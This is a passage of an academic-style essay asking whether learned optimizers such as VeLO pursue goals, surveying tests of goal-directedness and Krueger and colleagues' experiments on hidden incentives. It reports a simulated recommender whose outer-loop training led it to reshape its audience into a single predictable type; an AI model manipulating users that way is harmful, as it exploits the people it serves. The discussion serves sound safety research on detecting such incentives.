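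VeLO and its imitator still differ in the standard they were trained to meet. VeLO was trained to reach a low final loss, so a poor update on some task is a failure for VeLO, but the imitator succeeds if it reproduces that update exactly. Butlin presents goals largely as standards of this kind, and he says he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit. So VeLO could have a goal in his sense and still act entirely from habit. We would then know how to judge its updates, but that wouldn't help us predict them.

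### Is anything at stake for VeLO?

VeLO seems to have no stake in how a run turns out, since the final loss has no effect on it once it is frozen. The same is true of a frozen DQN and its score. Anyone who objects that pursuing an objective requires a stake must therefore say that neither system pursues anything, which goes against the way most researchers talk about game-playing programs.

A better reason for doubt is that VeLO has no known model of the outcome. Butlin's clear examples all store some estimate of what will follow from an action, although he doesn't require a model of the environment and DQN doesn't have one. DQN estimates the total reward after each move. R-Max learns which situations follow from which actions and searches several steps ahead. Even the simplest example, Monte Carlo control, records the total reward that followed each action in each situation and averages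 these records. When Butlin explains how goals arise, he says the learning system stores information about the relation between inputs and later feedback and uses it to modify itself.

An evolution strategy stores nothing of this kind. It compares the final losses of altered versions of VeLO, without recording which updates were responsible for the difference. The useful dependence on the clock is kept in $\phi$, but no part of the system has to contain an estimate of how good an update is. VeLO therefore satisfies Butlin's two conditions if we read them as being about what influenced the training, but it probably doesn't have a goal if we take his explanation of goals literally.

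The generous reading seems closer to his intentions, since Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to train networks to play the same sort of games as DQN. It would be odd if a difference in training records meant that one of two equally good players had a goal and the other didn't.

### A tuned schedule would qualify too

However, the generous reading also covers many rules that are much simpler than VeLO. One example is the earlier rule that starts to shrink its steps after 80 per cent of the run, if an evolution strategy chose the 80 per cent by scoring the final loss of complete runs. The rule's updates respond to gradients and to how much of the run has passed, and a learning process shaped that response. Its early steps affect its later gradients, and it takes large early steps because they led to lower final losses. It therefore meets both conditions in the same way as VeLO,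 although only one number in it is learned.

Butlin might reply that choosing this number is a bandit problem, where a system repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward, but its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. He says that systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents. Tuning the schedule does look like a bandit problem from the outer loop's side, because the outer loop picks a number, gets a score, and starts again with a new model.

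But VeLO's outer loop also picked a value of $\phi$, got a score and began again with a new model. If we treat each complete run as a single choice, VeLO's meta-training was also a bandit problem, with far more options. If we look instead at the updates within a run, both VeLO and the schedule went through episodes in which outputs affected later inputs, so neither description distinguishes the two.

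Plants raise a similar problem. Butlin suggests that it would count in favour of his proposal if most animals qualified as agents and most other organisms didn't. A plant that grows towards the light changes how much light it will receive later, and natural selection has favoured this way of growing because of its effects over whole lives. Butlin can exclude the plant by requiring learning rather than selection, and could say that meta-training is learning because it keeps modifying one set of numbers. But those numbers are fixed during a VeLO run, just as a plant's genes are fixed during its life, and the evolution strategy used in meta-training improves them by comparing many slightly different copies. It is hard to see why meta-training should give VeLO a goal if the plant has none.

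VeLO and the schedule differ most obviously during a run. VeLO takes smaller steps when its loss input rises, treats tensors differently from one another, and combines information from all of them, while the schedule would keep shrinking its steps by the same amounts whatever happened to the loss. That may well be a reason to say VeLO pursues a low final loss to a greater degree. But this reason depends on how VeLO works now, so it would apply equally to an exact imitator. If being trained on whole episodes gives VeLO a goal, then tuning the schedule's one number gives the schedule the same goal.

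## A one-parameter learner that cooperates with its future self

VeLO's mid-run rises in loss come from a network with hundreds of units and a clock among its inputs. But a learner with one adjustable number and no inputs can also accept less reward now and receive more later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built such a learner because they were worried about recommendation systems. A system that predicts what people will click can become more accurate by learning to predict its audience better or by changing that audience, for example by driving away people who are hard to predict.

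They call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, because the system's own outputs change the inputs it gets later. Training the system only on immediate results can discourage this, because it then gets no credit for having a more predictable audience tomorrow. The experiments test whether this still works when the training runs inside an outer loop.

### Playing against the previous move

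In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous action. The reward at each step is:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more immediate reward than cooperating. But cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward, whatever the learner does then. A learner that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2.

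The learner can't observe its previous action. Its whole policy is a single number $\theta$, which an S-shaped function converts into a probability $p$ of defecting. If $p$ stays the same, the average reward per step is $-p/2$, so the best long-run policy is never to defect.

The inner loop is REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. Krueger and colleagues set it to count only the immediate reward. With learning rate $\alpha$, the average change in $\theta$ at each step is then

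$$\frac{\alpha\,p(1-p)}{2}$$

where the 1/2 is the immediate gain from defecting. This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training always pushes towards defection. With a learning rate of 0.1, changes of this size would take a learner from defecting 10 per cent of the time to defecting half the time in about 270 steps. In the experiments, learners with no outer loop almost never ended up cooperating.

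### Copying the most successful learners

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had introduced this method to tune settings such as learning rates while models train. Many learners train in parallel. After every $T$ steps (the interval), the outer loop ranks them, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, each copy included $\theta$ as well as the learning rate, and the ranking used only the reward at the last step of the interval.

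With this outer loop and a large population, the learners often cooperated, although the inner loop and the rewards were the same as before. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and cooperation was more common in the larger ones, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. It was also more common with shorter intervals, which let the outer loop run more often.

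Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, when the inner and outer loops both used the reward from a single step. The outer loop therefore did not need to evaluate the learners over a longer period to favour cooperation.

REINFORCE in effect compares the two actions that one learner could take after a given previous action, and defecting always earns more. Population-based training instead compares different learners, each of which chose its previous action with nearly the same $\theta$ as its current one. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its current reward is likely to be higher. A learner's average reward per step is $-p/2$, so the ranking favours a low $p$.

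Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. There is no inner loop, and after every step the outer loop replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. The paper describes the first two steps, and the table continues the example by the same rule. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and the reward follows each letter.

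| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copy made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 2 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | 2 over 1 |
| 3 | D, −1/2 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | C, −1 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 5 | C, 0 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | 3 over 2 |
| 6 | C, 0 | C, −1 | C, 0 | 3 over 2 |

From step 7 on, everyone cooperates again. A defector beats the cooperators only on its first defection, because after that it plays against its own earlier defections. In the real experiment, the inner loop keeps pushing learners back towards defection, so the outcome depends on which loop has more influence.

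A longer period can also produce cooperation by itself. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted $\theta$ to raise the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation then appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. Suppose $p$ rises slightly for a whole interval. Each step gains half the amount of the rise, but every step after the first also loses the full amount, because the step before it was less cooperative. The total reward therefore changes by

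$$\frac{T}{2}-(T-1)=1-\frac{T}{2}$$

times the rise in $p$. Defecting more often pays at $T=1$, makes no difference at $T=2$, and costs reward over anything longer.

Population-based training can produce learners that seem far-sighted, even though this outer loop is itself quite short-sighted. Jaderberg and colleagues call it greedy, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that it can leave networks worse than a good hand-tuned learning-rate schedule would. Short-horizon bias causes a similar problem when step sizes are tuned.

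### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to prevent the unwanted cooperation. They run several copies of the environment, one for each learner, and move every learner to the next copy after each step. Each learner then plays against the previous action of the learner that was there before it.

If that other learner defects with probability $q$, the expected reward is

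$$\frac{p}{2}-q$$

A learner can no longer raise its own reward by cooperating, because the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. The ranking now favours a high $p$, as the inner loop does. When each learner stays in the same copy, $q$ equals $p$ and the formula gives $-p/2$ again.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

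Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a prediction task. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error and reduces the next step's by the other number's whole variance. Ordinary training kept the prediction low, population-based training often raised it above 0.5, and context swapping largely prevented that rise.

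### From the toy games to real systems

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click and chose one to show at the top. When a user saw an article, users of that type became more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The outer loop copied the most accurate of twenty networks every ten steps but didn't change any settings.

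With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but changes in the audience and its interests also grew faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them more of what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. The outer loop was associated with larger changes in the audience above 60 per cent accuracy and smaller changes at low accuracy.

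This comparison helps, but it can't fully separate cause from effect, because an audience of one type is also easier to predict. The researchers built the feedback into the simulation and call it "extremely crude", so we can learn little from it about the size of the effect on a real site. Context swapping didn't work here either. The researchers think the method is unsuitable when copies of the environment diverge, since the best recommendations then differ between copies.

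Some later safety proposals rely on training that ignores delayed effects. In *MONA* (2025), the learner optimizes its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. This should leave the learner with no reason to follow a multi-step plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Krueger and colleagues got far-sighted behaviour without changing the inner loop, which is a reason to test such a system together with any outer loop that selects among copies of it.

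Population-based training is also starting to be used to train language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight models on puzzles, mathematics, coding and simulated office tasks. The groups did better than eight separate runs with the same computation. The training problems came from fixed collections, so a model's answers couldn't make its later problems easier. Training on live users would be closer to the news simulation, though a population of eight is smaller than any that Krueger and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma.

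### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues describe these results in terms of incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

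In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises later reward with or without an outer loop, so the incentive to cooperate exists in both cases. A learner trained with REINFORCE alone does not act on that incentive, but adding population-based training can lead it to do so.

By these definitions, "pursued" means only "performed". About one learner in six starts with a $\theta$ below −1 and so cooperates at least 73 per cent of the time before receiving any reward. Taken literally, the definition implies that this learner is already pursuing the incentive. The researchers note that behaviour can occur incidentally when nothing encourages it, but their definition of pursuit doesn't exclude such cases. The definition works well enough for their purpose of detecting unwanted behaviour, but it can't help us decide whether a learned system has an objective.

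"Revealed" is more useful because it concerns what a learner would tend to do after training, but this makes it a property of the learning process more than of the finished policy. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post about using the game on language models, similarly says that the test was designed for learning algorithms rather than models. For instance, a language model might cooperate because it had learned to imitate far-sighted people, and its cooperation would then be weak evidence of what its training rewards.

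A stricter notion of pursuit would require the cooperation to depend on its later benefits. The frozen policy doesn't meet this requirement, because a learner with a fixed $\theta$ would cooperate just as often if we changed the table so that past cooperation earned nothing. Restarting the inner loop without the outer one wouldn't help, since REINFORCE would push the learner towards defection under either table.

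The whole population with its outer loop is a better candidate, because what it produces depends on who benefits. When context swapping gave the benefit of cooperation to other learners, most of the cooperation disappeared. Even so, when the outer loop used population-based training, it never scored future reward. In Sober's terms, it selected for high reward at the latest step, and the result was selection of cooperative learners.

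The case is also awkward for Butlin's proposal. The second REINFORCE loop scored learners over many steps, so its scores reflected the later effects of cooperation, as he requires. But he also requires an agent to vary its outputs in response to inputs, and this policy has no inputs. He can therefore deny that the policy has a goal, although it gives up immediate reward as reliably as any system he would count as an agent.

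### Cooperation without an outer loop

A second control experiment had no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Here, each estimate was the average immediate reward that had followed the action, and the learner took a random action 10 per cent of the time.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its previous action, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and most of its defection follows defection. This makes cooperating look better than it is at the moment of choice.

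Suppose a learner has cooperated 100 times with an average reward of −0.07 and defected 9 times with an average of −0.10. By chance, it explores by defecting after a cooperation and gets 1/2. The average for defecting rises to −0.04, so the learner defects again, but this time it gets −1/2 and the average falls to about −0.082. It then returns to cooperating. The first cooperation after a defection gives a reward of −1, but this lowers the average for cooperating only to about −0.079, still above the average for defecting. After that, the learner gets 0 each time it cooperates.

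In three of the first five runs, the learner cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Across thirty runs, ten learners mostly cooperated, and both of their averages stayed close to −0.07. The others came to defect consistently. Cooperation also persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

The researchers gave each learner an invented memory of defecting after a defection and getting −1/2, and made it begin as though it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a learner can behave far-sightedly without being selected for it or estimating future reward, but not that Q-learners usually cooperate in this game.

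In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, the economists Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analysed a similar effect between two separate Q-learners playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against each other. When both defect, each soon lowers its estimate of the value of defecting, but its estimate for cooperating changes little because it rarely tries cooperating. Both therefore go back to cooperating at about the same time. The effect disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

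Misleading estimates can also keep reward low. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) shows that when a learner's actions change a hidden state, its estimates can keep it choosing actions that lead back to poor states, even if it occasionally explores. So the same kind of error can make a learner look patient in one environment and foolish in another, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether later rewards helped produce it.

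### Selecting a policy or a way of learning

These experiments also provide only limited evidence about learned update rules because population-based training copied $\theta$, which is the policy itself. The outer loop could spread cooperation by copying a cooperative learner, without finding a better way for learners to learn. In the news simulation, population-based training changed no settings and still increased the changes in the audience. Jaderberg and colleagues also found that copying network weights alone improved performance on a set of three-dimensional game levels, although copying and adjusting the settings as well worked best.

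A direct test for update rules would let the outer loop change only the learning rate and start every learner with a new random $\theta$. In the prisoner's dilemma, untrained learners defect half the time on average and get −1/4 per step, while successful training takes them towards −1/2. An outer loop that scored the reward at the end of training should therefore favour a learning rate close to zero, because learners that learned less would get more reward.

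The outer loop would do better still if the learning rate could be negative. The average change in $\theta$ would then be negative, so learners would become more cooperative and their reward would rise towards 0. (Jaderberg and colleagues often multiplied the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, which could never make it negative.) Learning with a negative rate would be an update rule in the full sense, selected for its effect on final reward, and it would make cooperation more likely at every step even though cooperating always lowers the immediate reward.

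But the only learned part of this rule would be one negative number. In a task where actions had no later effects, the same number would train learners to choose the worst action available. The rule would make learners give up immediate reward whether or not they could gain anything later, so it would be hard to say that the rule pursues later reward.

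## Behavioural tests of goal-directedness applied to update rules

A learner with a negative learning rate would look patient in one environment and perverse in another. On the behavioural view, we account for this by looking for the objective that best predicts what a rule does across many situations. We still need criteria for which behaviour counts and how good the predictions have to be. Philosophers and engineers have proposed such tests since the 1940s. Their differences are easiest to see when we apply them to the same four systems: a ball in a bowl, a thermostat, plain gradient descent and a frozen learned rule.

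The gradient descent example is again the loss $(w-3)^2$ with a step size of 0.1, starting from $w=0$. The learned rule can usually be as simple as a schedule of step sizes that an outer loop tuned and then stopped changing.

### Feedback and persistence

The oldest test comes from "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a 1943 article by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They explained purposeful behaviour mainly by negative feedback, in which signals about the distance to a goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. For example, a thermostat switches the heater off when the room is warm enough. In gradient descent, the gradient shrinks in magnitude from −6 to −4.8 as $w$ moves from 0 to 0.6, so the next step is shorter. The force on a ball also shrinks towards the bottom of the bowl, but the ball has no sensor.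 It also doesn't supply the energy for its own motion, which the article required of purposeful behaviour.

A system that uses feedback can also fail to reach its goal. The article describes patients with damage to the cerebellum who try to lift a glass of water to their mouths but overshoot by more with each swing, until the water spills. Gradient descent with a step size of 1.1 similarly overshoots by more at each step, going from 0 to 6.6, then to −1.32, then to about 8.18.

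A frozen learned rule usually receives gradients too, so it passes this test for the inner loss. It less clearly gets feedback about its meta-objective, because no signal during a run indicates how the whole run will score or how the rule did on other tasks.

Two philosophers of science then looked for a test that depended less on a system's mechanism. Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), proposed plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from many starting points and by many routes. Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in later lectures, put more weight on persistence, the ability to compensate for disturbances along the way. Gradient descent has both properties. It brings $w$ to 3 from 0 or from 10, and $w$ returns to 3 if we push it to −5 halfway through. But a ball also reaches the bottom of the bowl from any side and comes back after a push,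 which is a problem for both tests.

Nagel wanted to exclude such cases, so he required the disturbance and the compensating change to be independent of each other. A ball's position in a bowl fixes the force that pushes it back, but a cold room doesn't fix whether the heater is on, because someone could have wired the thermostat backwards. Gradient descent meets this condition if we think of it as a program that could have had a plus sign where the minus is. If we take the formula as given, however, the distance from $w$ to 3 fixes the next step, just as the ball's position fixes the force on it. Whether a system meets the condition therefore depends on which facts we hold constant.

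### Goals that do not exist

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that things can have goals that don't exist. A cat crouching in front of an empty mouse hole is waiting for a mouse, even though no mouse is there to send signals and no route leads to one. Scheffler also pointed out that one piece of behaviour can meet the cybernetic conditions for several goals at once.

Training runs can lack a reachable goal too. The loss $e^{-w}$ has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero as $w$ grows, so gradient descent keeps raising $w$ indefinitely. This poses little problem for the claim that gradient descent pursues a lower loss, since we can describe its goal as lowering the loss rather than reaching a minimum.

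The objection matters more for the meta-objective. Suppose we use Lion, which a search selected for performance on held-out data, to train a classifier on photographs with random labels. Held-out accuracy can't rise above chance, so Lion can't achieve its supposed goal. It still computes its updates in the usual way and can lower the training loss if the model is large enough. We say that the cat is waiting in vain for a mouse partly because of what we believe is going on inside it. Feedback and persistence give us no such evidence that Lion is trying in vain to raise held-out accuracy, and the only goal they support is lowering the training loss.

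Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a modern version of the persistence test that does not refer to purpose. It defines an optimizing system as a part of the world that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, and Flint stresses that every basin has an edge beyond which the ball goes somewhere else. Gradient descent on $(w-3)^2$ with a step size of 0.1 converges to the target, $w=3$, from any starting point. With a step size of 1.1, it diverges unless it starts there.

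Flint writes that we can "tip the world into such a basin and then let go", which describes starting a training run well. But the basin is a property of the update rule, the model and the loss together. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that his proposal doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment.

### Making up for a disturbance

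The right disturbance can distinguish convergence on a low inner loss from convergence on the meta-objective. In the earlier noisy task with a single direction, the schedule 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on was best for the next, average and final loss. Over 100 steps, it reduces the expected loss, excluding the constant noise term, from 0.5 to about 0.005.

Suppose something resets the parameter after 50 steps, so that its mean square is 1 and the expected loss is 0.5 again. The frozen schedule continues with steps of 1/52, 1/53 and so on, and ends with a loss of 0.130. A rule that detected the reset and returned to a step of 1/2 would end with a loss of 0.010.

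The frozen schedule passes Nagel's test for the inner loss, because the loss falls again after the disturbance. But it ends with a loss thirteen times higher than it needed to be. It makes up for the rise in the loss and does very little to make up for the damage to the run's score. (A larger rule that receives the loss as an input might do better, which would be worth testing.)

Meta-training converges on the meta-objective by changing the update rule itself. If we alter one of the rule's step sizes while the outer loop is running, the outer loop tends to move it back, but if we alter it after meta-training, the change remains.

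### The intentional stance

The tests so far check whether a system reaches or returns to some state. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett instead asked how we can best predict what a system will do. With the physical stance, we predict from the laws of nature and the system's physical make-up. With the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations.

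This approach is now common in work on AI. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), for example, describes goal-directedness as acting "as if in the pursuit of a particular objective".

The intentional stance adds nothing for the ball, since we can predict from physics where it will roll. For update rules, the main alternative is the design stance. Someone who knows that VeLO came from a search for low final training loss can predict that it will usually reach a low loss, without supposing that it believes or wants anything. The intentional stance would be worth adopting only if a rule did something we wouldn't expect from its design, such as reaching a low loss by new means when the usual ones fail.

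### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer considers two kinds of explanation for a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A device follows some mapping from inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over a set of possible devices, and $M_g$ the same average over a set of possible agents. If both kinds are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

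$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

Their informal examples come from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics gives the better prediction. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo purely reacts to the board, but saying that it wants to win is much easier than listing its weights.

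They also built a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons, while a device chooses its next move based on its last move and the type of square in front of it, which might lead it to follow the walls, for example.

The formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for the grid can also be applied to update rules. Suppose we record only whether $w$ goes up or down, and we observe five steps from below 3 and five from above, all towards 3. An agent with the goal $w=3$ and an unknown rate of mistakes produces this record with probability 1/11. A device that reacts to the sign of the gradient in a way we don't know beforehand produces it with probability 1/36, because we have to learn its reaction to each sign separately. The probability that the system is an agent is then 36/47, or about 0.77. If we already know how the device is supposed to react and only its rate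 of mistakes is unknown, it also produces the record with probability 1/11, and the probability that the system is an agent is one half.

Neither answer would change if we had instead watched a thermostat switch on five times in the cold and off five times in the warm, or released a ball five times on each side of a bowl. The answers differ, 0.77 against 0.5, only because of what the observer knew about devices.

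Recording the size of each step changes the result again. An agent that wanted the lowest possible loss and could choose any step would go straight to 3, but gradient descent goes to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.46. The formula for gradient descent predicts exactly these steps, so the device explanation fits much better, as it did with the stone.

The relevant comparison is with the shortest description of what a rule does, which can be much shorter than a list of its weights, so even a rule as large as VeLO may be unlike the Go network. One of the recurrent optimizers that researchers reverse-engineered behaved almost exactly like tuned momentum, which takes only a line or two to describe. The goal is also a less precise predictor for an update rule than for a Go network, because a great many updates are sensible ways to lower the loss, while often only a few moves are sensible ways to win a game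 of Go.

Kenton and colleagues see two problems with this method. If a system makes only one choice between two options, any description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. The method also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may count something as an agent because that behaviour happens to be ideal. Their example is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe.

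### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's main example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. The mouse is an agent because it would start going left if we moved the cheese there and let it find out. A rock in a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

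Applied to the four systems, the test gives these results:

| System | Change | What the system does | What its creators would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | A hammer at the bottom now breaks the ball | Rolls down as before | Nobody designed it to roll |
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | Switches on in the cold as before | Reversed the wiring |
| Gradient descent | The update now moves $w$ the opposite way | Moves away from the minimum | Changed the sign |
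| Frozen learned step size | As for gradient descent | Moves away from the minimum | Chosen a negative step size |

Kenton and colleagues themselves use the thermostat as an example. They conclude that a thermostat that is already built is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same about most reinforcement learning, where a trained policy would change only if someone retrained it in a new environment.

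The creator of the learned step size is an outer loop. In the one-parameter example, the loss after two steps is $9(1-2\phi)^4$, which is lowest at $\phi=0.5$. If the updates were reversed, the loss would be $9(1+2\phi)^4$, and the outer loop would move $\phi$ towards −0.5. So the rule adapts to the reversal during meta-training, but not once it is frozen.

Gradient descent seems to do better on a behavioural test of goal-directedness if we change the loss. If the minimum moves from 3 to −3, the first step from $w=0$ is −0.6 instead of 0.6. The policy has changed if we describe it as a function from the current $w$ to a step, but if we describe it as a function from the gradient to a step, it is still "multiply by −0.1". Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice of variables.

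Their formal procedure includes a further check that gives a clearer answer. A real decision should stop responding to a goal once the decision no longer affects that goal. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese should no longer change the choice. Gradient descent fails this check. If we discard all its updates and leave $w$ at 0, it still computes the gradient, and its output still depends on where the minimum is. Adam, Lion and frozen learned rules fail for the same reason, since they react to gradients whether or not anyone uses their updates.

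Meta-training passes this check. If we discard the updates, every $\phi$ ends with the same loss, so the outer loop has no basis for selecting one $\phi$ over another, wherever the minimum is. Meta-training also selects a different schedule if we score final loss instead of average loss. This is good evidence that the rule in meta-training pursues the meta-objective and the frozen rule doesn't. But it doesn't distinguish learned rules from hand-written ones, because the people who designed Adam would also have changed its sign.

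In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that most people think of an agent as a physical thing, not as a thing plus the process that made it. Another commenter asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy. A co-author of the paper replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He contrasts this with "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them.

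A frozen rule, whose own parameters never change, could have some of this ability. For example, it could cope with reversed updates by reversing direction whenever its last step raised the loss.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimizes some utility function. A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, as the negative of the loss does.

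To get predictions from a utility function, they assume that the system is as random as it can be while still achieving a given level of expected utility. For a single decision, this means choosing option $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d']}}$$

The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta=0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes almost certain. Decisions in sequence need a longer formula that also takes later choices into account. The score of a policy $\pi$ is then

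$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi_\beta(D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

where the sum runs over the decisions $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options in each. It compares the best prediction from the utility function with a prediction that all options are equally likely.

Suppose cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, and a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best fit is $\beta=\log 2$, which also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for pure chance, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

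MEG is zero if the system can't affect the utility, and it doesn't change if the utility is multiplied by a constant. It also depends on how easy the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG in a small grid with a cliff and a goal square. When they added more goal squares, the best policy's score for reaching any of them fell, because more policies would have done well. Similarly, if almost any update would lower the loss on a task, the fact that a learned update rule lowers it is only weak evidence that the rule has that goal.

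But if we treat the direction in which a ball rolls as a decision, a ball that always rolls downhill scores 0.69 for the goal of being lower, the same as the perfect mouse. The calculation treats rolling uphill as an option, although the ball could never have rolled that way. A thermostat and gradient descent also get the maximum score if we record only the direction of their responses.

### A two-step example

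MEG is more informative when two objectives recommend different actions. Suppose a rule makes two updates. The first is either A, which takes the loss to 3, or B, which takes it to 5. The second either leaves the loss unchanged or reduces it, to 1 after A or to 0 after B.

| Path | Final loss | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, then 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, then 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B, then 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B, then 5 | 5 | 10 |

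A rule that takes B and then reaches 0 follows the only path with the best final loss. With a large $\beta$, the final loss predicts both choices with near certainty, so the rule scores the maximum for two binary choices, $2\log 2$, or about 1.39.

For the summed loss, each path has a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta}$ raised to the power of its sum. The probability of the rule's path is therefore

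$$\frac{1}{e^{\beta}+1+e^{-\beta}+e^{-5\beta}}$$

This peaks at about 0.303 when $\beta\approx0.375$, only slightly above the 0.25 expected by chance. The score is $\log 0.303-\log 0.25$, or about 0.19. A rule that takes A and then reaches 1 scores 1.39 for summed loss and 0.24 for final loss. So in this example, MEG clearly separates a rule that accepts a higher loss now from one that doesn't.

MEG also counts reliably doing the worst thing as a sign of goal-directedness, because it allows a negative $\beta$. If the utility depends only on the loss after the first step, the rule that takes B gets 0.69, more than it got for the summed loss, even though B is the worse choice for that utility. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance, which would give −0.69 here.

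A fixed script that always makes the same two updates, without using any input, gets exactly the same scores as a rule that works out the consequences. We can separate them by varying the task. Suppose the first two updates are buttons whose effects are swapped in half the runs, and the rule can see which arrangement it faces. A rule that always finds B and then reaches 0 still scores 1.39 for final loss. If the script's second button always gives the better result, the script ends at 0 in half the runs and at 1 in the others, and its score falls to about 0.54. VeLO passes a similar test because its late drop in loss moves with the planned length of the run, but a simple schedule based on a clock also passes.

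A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues limits what any such test can show. If a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system's score for some utility defined on that variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. An update rule affects the final loss only through the model's final parameters, so a high score for final loss can't exclude the possibility that the rule aims at certain parameter values.

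### Newer tests

A system can perform poorly because it lacks ability rather than because it lacks the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a system's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. The score is 1 if the system does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance.

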